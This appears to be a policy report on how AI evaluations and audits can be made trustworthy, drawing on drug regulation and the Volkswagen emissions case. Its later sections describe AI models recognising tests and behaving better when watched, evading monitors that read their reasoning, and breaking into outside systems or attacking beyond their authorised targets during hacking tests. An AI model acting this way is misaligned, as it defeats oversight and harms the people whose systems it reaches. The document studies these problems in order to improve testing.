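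Re-checks of AI tests would be harder to interpret. The Gujarat engineers used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so a large gap between their results was good evidence of cheating. In the earlier ring-trial example, two honest laboratories running the refusal test could differ by nearly nine percentage points. A bonus for agreeing with the second laboratory would partly reward luck. Someone would have to measure the test's normal error before anyone could use re-checks to judge auditors.

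Because there are so few AI developers, random re-checks would also be less likely to catch a dishonest auditor. If each report had a one-in-five chance of a re-check, a Gujarat audit team that falsified reports for 15 plants, the most it could audit in a year, would have less than a 4 per cent chance of escaping every re-check (0.8 to the fifteenth power). An AI auditor that falsified reports for its only two clients would have a 64 per cent chance. Repeating part of every AI audit would be safer, and with so few developers the extra cost would be manageable.

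Polluting plants also took honest audits seriously because the law set a limit for each pollutant and the regulator punished plants that went far over it. No published standard sets a threshold for a dangerous AI capability, so an honest report on such a capability might have no consequences.

It also matters who pays for the central fund. Researchers paid for it in Gujarat, so the trial did not test a fund that the industry controls. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that would be funded by the leading AI developers and would test models those developers volunteer. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, objects that this would put the measurement "inside the institutions being measured". Taylor helped set up the US government's AI testing institute and now runs an AI company. Making the fees compulsory would answer only part of this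 objection.

### A proposal for auditing AI developers

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues set out in *Frontier AI Auditing* how independent audits of the most advanced AI developers could work. Auditors would check a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would include models that a company uses only internally.

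The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the suggested minimum |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more access to private information and less reliance on the company's word | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
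| AAL-3 | A fuller picture of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any important way | Not yet feasible |

The FAA's knowledge of MCAS was closer to the first level, because it depended on what Boeing chose to report. An auditor with the access intended for the second level might have found the simulator result, which appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents between 2015 and 2018.

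Depending on the level, auditors would examine the inside of the model, the training process, the company's use of computing power and its governance records, and would interview staff. Companies could protect their most sensitive secrets by showing them to only a few auditors on the company's premises, or by having an AI system summarise them. The summaries would need careful checking, since auditors would have to rely on them. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse automatically when those conditions changed. This rule would have helped with MCAS, because the 2016 redesign would have cancelled any earlier finding about the software.

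Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a developer. They propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of American public companies. But those companies still choose and pay their own financial auditors, so copying the board would leave the main conflict of interest in place. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors but do not settle on one.

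Some of the 48 authors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from more demand for audits. But they are open about the limits of auditing. If the two highest levels are not feasible, no auditor can yet rule out serious deception by a developer.

### A simulation of the evaluation market

Nobody has run a trial like Gujarat's on AI evaluators, but *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), published in October, simulates some of the same incentives. The simulation includes six AI developers, one evaluator, a regulator, the media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. Over 40 simulated months, developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, and customers choose a developer partly by its published scores. Language models make the main decisions in some runs, and fixed rules make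 them in others.

Each developer has a skill level in each of six areas, such as coding, knowledge and safety, and each benchmark score is a weighted average of these skills plus noise. Customers' satisfaction depends on the skills they need, which may be weighted differently. The main measure is the gap between a developer's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match the benchmark.

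The main experiment compared public benchmark questions with private ones. When language models made the decisions, private questions narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap widened because the simulation assumes that private questions test a slightly different mix of skills. For example, if a developer scores 50 for knowledge and 70 for reasoning, and a medical benchmark's private version moves 15 per cent of the weight from knowledge to reasoning, the score rises by three points, although the model is no better at medicine.

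Keeping questions secret is therefore not enough to make a test trustworthy. Whoever holds them should also check that they measure the same thing as the public questions, because outsiders cannot.

A smaller experiment made the evaluator a business that charges developers for each attempt at a benchmark and publishes each developer's best result. Developers that pay also get early information about new benchmarks. In two runs with language models, the gap between scores and satisfaction widened by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The market became less concentrated in those two runs but more concentrated, on average, in 30 runs with fixed rules, though neither result was statistically reliable.

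Dave and colleagues present all this as a source of hypotheses rather than predictions, which seems right, since their assumptions largely determine the results. But the effect of paying for repeated attempts can be calculated without a simulation. As the first section explained, a model whose true refusal rate is 94 per cent has about a one-in-three chance of reaching a 95 per cent pass mark on 200 random requests. If it were tested on ten separate draws and only the best result were reported, it would pass about 98 per cent of the time. Dave and colleagues cite a real case in which Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Registering tests in advance would help here too, if evaluators also had to publish every result.

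### When tests escape the laboratory

Whoever runs the tests also has to run them safely. In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their AI systems had hacked into other organisations' computers during testing, Taylor reports. In perhaps the most serious case, a system using OpenAI's models found a security loophole during a test of its hacking skills and used it to get into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own test until five days later.

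A standard that specified only the tasks and the scoring would not have prevented this. Helmet laboratories need few precautions to protect their neighbours, but a hacking test can harm people who never agreed to take part. The standard therefore has to cover the laboratory as well as the method, as Good Laboratory Practice does for chemical tests, and add rules on containment. For hacking tests, it could require a laboratory to:

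- cut the test system off from the internet, or allow only connections that someone has approved in advance
- watch the logs while the test is running, not just afterwards
- name a person with the authority to stop the test
- warn any outside organisation that the model reaches, within a fixed number of hours

An accreditation body could check a laboratory's isolation and monitoring by placing a harmless decoy outside the test environment and seeing whether a model can reach it and how soon the staff notice. However, a strictly isolated model has no internet access, so it may perform worse than a real attacker's model would. A laboratory could reduce this problem by building realistic copies of the systems that attackers target.

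These requirements make independent testing more expensive, because a small auditing firm would need containment at least as good as a large developer's. Each laboratory that holds a copy of an unreleased model is also another place it could be stolen from. Taylor favours placing government evaluators inside the developers' teams, which avoids sending the model elsewhere and gives the evaluators better access. Unlike the FAA's designees, these evaluators would be paid by the government, but they would still depend on the developer's equipment and on its staff to explain the model.

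## Does passing a test predict safety in use? Evidence from medicines, cars and AI models

An honest, independent laboratory can run a reliable test correctly and still pass a dangerous product. This can happen in three ways, all of which are possible with the refusal test.

| Why a pass can mislead | In the refusal example |
|---|---|
| The test measures the wrong thing | The model refuses to give a nerve agent recipe but explains each step when a user asks about it separately |
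| Use differs from the test | The evaluator sends single requests in English, while users hold long conversations in many languages |
| The product is tuned to the test | The model refuses the 200 requests because they were in its training data, or because it recognises a test |

Drug regulators have long dealt with tests that measured the wrong thing or did not match real use. Volkswagen's diesel car is the best-known example of a product tuned to its test.

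### Heart drugs that passed on a substitute outcome

Drug trials often measure a substitute outcome, such as blood pressure or tumour size, because counting deaths can take years. In the 1980s the FDA approved the drugs encainide and flecainide on evidence that they suppressed irregular heartbeats. Irregular beats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so many doctors expected the drugs to save lives.

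A later trial counted deaths and included only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed, so the drugs had passed the substitute test in every patient. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo (Echt and colleagues, 1991).

The FDA still approves some drugs on substitute outcomes but requires the company to confirm the benefit afterwards. In 2008 it approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer because the drug delayed tumour growth. Further trials did not show that patients lived longer, and the FDA revoked its approval for that use in 2011.

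Multiple-choice questions about viruses are a similar substitute for measuring whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. An uplift study measures that more directly but takes longer. A regulator could accept the questions provisionally and set a date for the uplift study.

### What the early trials of Vioxx missed

The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, mainly on months-long trials of pain relief and stomach damage. Many patients then took it for years. In 2000 a trial of about 8,000 people found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck, which made Vioxx, argued that naproxen was protecting the heart.

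A three-year trial against a placebo ruled out that explanation. Bresalier and colleagues (2005) counted 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events in 3,059 patient-years on Vioxx (1.50 per 100) and 26 in 3,327 patient-years on placebo (0.78 per 100). Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, more than five years after its approval.

A short trial would probably have missed the difference. With 1,000 patients in each group for three months, the same rates would produce about four events on Vioxx and two on placebo, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

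Most approved drugs stay on the market. According to *How safe are new drugs?*, Canada eventually withdrew 4.2 per cent of the drugs it approved between 1990 and 2009. In a US study, the American share was 2.9 per cent (16 of 548). These figures understate how often approval missed a serious problem, because regulators often add a warning and leave the drug on sale.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

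Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency has worked to deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals clustered in the weeks before the deadlines. It compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
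|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A new "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| The maker discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2 per cent of other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10 per cent of drugs approved near a deadline were withdrawn. Because withdrawals are rare, the confidence interval is wide and would run from under 3 per cent to 36 per cent.

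FDA staff objected that the researchers had misclassified some drugs and that the agency's own data showed no statistically significant difference. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data, repeated the analysis and said the pattern still held. Carpenter reported a similar link in 2012 with different co-authors. The deadlines may not be the only cause, because difficult applications take longer to review and may also involve riskier drugs.

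AI evaluators also often work to a release date. The US framework, for example, provides 30 days of early access. A standard could at least require evaluators to report which tests they did not have time to finish.

### What monitoring after approval adds

A side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000 has only a 26 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a trial of 3,000 people. Among a million users, it would affect about 100. Monitoring after approval can therefore find harms that no affordable trial would, provided that people report them and others investigate the reports.

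The number of adverse reaction reports is hard to interpret on its own. In Canada, it rose by 799 per cent between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions rose by 107 per cent. The share of drugs later withdrawn stayed about the same. *How safe are new drugs?* suggests that reporting may have improved while reviews before approval became less strict, but these figures are not enough to confirm that.

Monitoring can also be very slow. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians, calls the agency's reporting system underdeveloped and cites the fluoroquinolone antibiotics as an example. The FDA approved one of these drugs, ciprofloxacin, in 1987. In 2016 it warned that the side effects of fluoroquinolones generally outweighed the benefits for patients with certain common infections who had other options.

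The evidence is stronger when reports lead to a proper comparison. In 2009 the campaign group Public Citizen asked the FDA to ban sibutramine, a weight-loss drug. It cited adverse-event reports and early results from a large trial of the drug's effects on the heart. According to *Petitioning the FDA to Improve Pharmaceutical, Device and Public Health Safety*, the petition was the only one of its kind between 2001 and 2013 that the FDA granted in full and that led to major safety action on a prescription drug. Sibutramine left the American market in 2010.

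### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

Unlike these drugs, Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect when they were being tested. Laboratories tested the cars' emissions on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds. The US Environmental Protection Agency (2015) found that the engine software tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The steering wheel's position could indicate a test because nobody steers a car on rollers, even though its wheels are turning.

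*How They Did It* (Contag and colleagues, 2017) later examined the software, which compared the distance the car had travelled at each moment with the distances expected in official tests. While the two matched, the pollution controls worked fully. When they stopped matching, the software switched to settings that let out far more nitrogen oxides, up to 40 times the American limit.

In 2014, Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University exposed the problem without seeing the code. They put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

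California's regulator then ran its own tests, including some that departed from the standard schedule. Volkswagen recalled cars for a software update, but this did not solve the problem. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software behind the deception.

### The EU's move to road tests

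The EU had begun work on a road test before the scandal, and made it compulsory for new types of car from September 2017. A driver takes the car through town, country and motorway traffic for 90 to 120 minutes with portable instruments attached. The exact route and speeds vary, so software has no fixed pattern to recognise. The EU also replaced its laboratory test with a more realistic one.

The EU limited diesel cars to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Because road results vary more than laboratory results, it at first let cars emit 2.1 times that limit, or 168 milligrams, in road tests. It later cut the multiple to 1.43, or about 114 milligrams. A realistic AI test may also need a wider margin than a laboratory one.

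Authorities must now also test cars already in use, and the European Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. A manufacturer therefore has to keep following the rules after a new model is approved.

### How well AI models recognise tests

Language models can often distinguish a test from real use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed these to 12 models and asked, for example, whether the conversation served a practical purpose or measured performance.

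Researchers scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests may be especially easy to spot. One Google model classed requests from a public set of this kind as tests at least 90 per cent of the time, whichever question it was asked.

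These scores partly depend on the method. Every model judged conversations written by Anthropic's models to be more like real use, so the mix of records could change the ranking. Direct questions also measure what a model can recognise when asked, which may be more than it recognises unprompted.

Researchers can check whether a model recognises tests by examining its internal activity instead of asking it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on this activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether an advanced model was misaligned, because the model referred to being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

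OpenAI reported the same problem in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, which describes its tests of the model. Mowshowitz reproduces the main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The two models scored similarly on most alignment tests, but Mowshowitz argues that this may hide a decline, because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve.

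### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently, so the important evidence comes from experiments that change whether it recognises the test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that in 2025 Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal features linked to recognising a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Even then, it was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement over them.

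Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, ran a similar experiment on another model. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* says that covert behaviour increased when Apollo removed the passages in which the model reasoned about being evaluated.

Other studies found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only 5 of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than one percentage point between settings. Another found that written remarks about being tested had limited effect on what models did. The size of the problem therefore seems to vary widely between models, so a committee could not apply one standard correction to all of them.

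A model that behaves even moderately better when it recognises a test could pass one it would otherwise fail. Suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 90 per cent otherwise. If it recognises 80 per cent of the test requests, it will score 97.2 per cent. If it mistakes 10 per cent of real requests for tests, its refusal rate in use will be 90.9 per cent. With a pass mark of 95 per cent, the model would pass by about two points even though its refusal rate in use would be about four points below the mark.

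### How far the Volkswagen comparison holds

Cars and AI models are comparable under test, in that both detect signs that they are being tested and perform better in the laboratory than in use. Regulators can respond to both by making tests less predictable and by measuring performance after release.

The comparison with Volkswagen fails on intent, because its engineers wrote the test-detection software deliberately. Investigators could therefore find the instructions, and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. An AI model may learn to respond to signs of a test without any engineer intending it, because training rewards behaviour that scores well.

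A rule against deliberate cheating would therefore miss most cases. A better rule would cover the effect, for example by requiring developers to measure and report any material difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use. EU car law already defines a forbidden "defeat device" largely by its effect on emissions in normal driving.

The direction of the error can also differ. Volkswagen's cars always looked cleaner in the test than on the road. Li and colleagues note that an AI model may behave better in a test because someone is watching, or worse because it treats the scenario as a game in which nothing real can be damaged.

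### Leaked test questions

A model can become tuned to a test without recognising it, because published questions and answers can leak into its training data. Suppose a model can answer 60 per cent of 200 questions without having seen them before, but has memorised the answers to 50 of them. It will get those 50 right and 60 per cent of the other 150, for a score of 70 per cent. The score on a refusal test could be inflated in the same way if the model had learned to refuse the requests in the test but not similar ones.

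An evaluator can check for this by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote a new set of school arithmetic problems to match a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new set, but the most advanced ones showed little sign of a drop.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently publicised flaws in a browser component. Astra still did much better than an earlier OpenAI model, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain all of its skill.

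### NIST's hidden test data

Keeping the questions secret from the start avoids the need for constant replacement. NIST launched a voluntary programme for this in July 2026, the AI Technology Evaluation. NIST (2026) describes how it works:

1. An outside organisation gives NIST a dataset that nobody else can access, and a task to perform on it.
2. A developer submits a model.
3. NIST runs the model on the hidden data in an isolated environment.
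4. It publishes the model's name, task, scores and margins of error on a public leaderboard.

The isolated environment matters because evaluators who test a model through the developer's online service send the developer every question. A standard could require evaluators to run the model on their own computers, or require the developer to delete its records of the test.

The programme began with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), 10,000 on checking human genetic variants and 3,000 on spotting public safety events in images. These tests measure how well models perform useful tasks, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes the programme as focused on model safety. NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tests, and could host one for dangerous capabilities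 in the same way.

Hiding test data only prevents leaks. A model can still recognise the style of a test it has never seen, and the test can still measure the wrong thing. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that people should not expect similar results on new data and tasks.

### Surprise tests and realistic tests

Once a model is on sale, an evaluator could test it in ordinary use, as the West Virginia researchers did with cars. They would open normal customer accounts, spread the test requests over several weeks and mix them with harmless ones. If the model refused 97 per cent of 200 requests in the official test and 91 per cent of 200 similar requests sent this way, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 1 per cent of the time.

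Developers often suspend accounts that send dangerous requests, so a standard or law would have to protect approved testers. Surprise tests also come too late to inform the decision to release a model.

Before release, evaluators can make the test more realistic. Anthropic rewrote implausible scenarios in Petri, its automated tool for testing alignment, and added a filter for unrealistic ones. Across ten models, both changes reduced how often the models showed signs of recognising a test. Evaluators can also take real conversations, remove the last reply and have the new model write another. That comes close to real use, but it requires access to users' private conversations and works poorly for tasks in which the model's actions change what happens next.

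If the developer allows access to the model's internals, a standard could require the evaluator to repeat the test while suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested, as Anthropic did. A large change in the result would be a reason not to rely on the original score. But suppression may also disrupt other parts of the model, so a small change would be hard to interpret.

### Monitoring and incident reports

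Rare failures can show up much faster in a popular AI service than in a drug. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests, a test of 10,000 requests has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one. A service with 10 million requests a day would produce about ten such answers daily. However, someone has to notice them, and a person who asks for a nerve agent recipe and gets it will not report it. Developers can search their own records, but not those of people who have downloaded a model and run it themselves.

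Monitoring is most useful when an incident changes the test for every later model. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, OpenAI wrote a new evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. In that evaluation, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

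AISI got a less reassuring result when it simulated hacking exercises with Astra's protective filters switched off. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different scenarios, and Astra may have treated AISI's as unreal. But the zero in OpenAI's test did not mean the behaviour had gone. In a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

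A standard could therefore require evaluators to turn each serious incident into several new scenarios and to keep some of them from the developer. Developers would also have to share incident reports with whoever maintains the test. But monitoring can only limit harm that has already begun. Merck could withdraw Vioxx when the evidence became clear, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. One successful attack with a biological weapon could also kill many people before any regulator reacted.

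### The cost of secrecy

When a test's questions are secret, outsiders cannot check them. Researchers could find the errors in τ-bench's answer keys because its tasks were public. If a hidden test had the same faults, regulators could rely on misleading results for years. Secrecy also makes it easier for an evaluator to favour a developer, since nobody else can tell whether the questions were too easy.

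NIST reduces this problem by publishing a plan for each test, along with the number of trials and the scoring measure, while hiding the data. A standard could go further and give independent reviewers, including some chosen by the developer's critics, access to the data under confidentiality agreements. The evaluator could also publish a digital fingerprint of the questions before testing, so that anyone could later confirm that the evaluator had not changed them.

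Publishing test questions after their last use would let everyone check them, not only the reviewers. This would work for most requests that test whether a model refuses, but some tests of dangerous capabilities contain information that could help an attacker for decades. The public would have to rely on the reviewers to check those tests, so it matters a great deal who appoints the reviewers.
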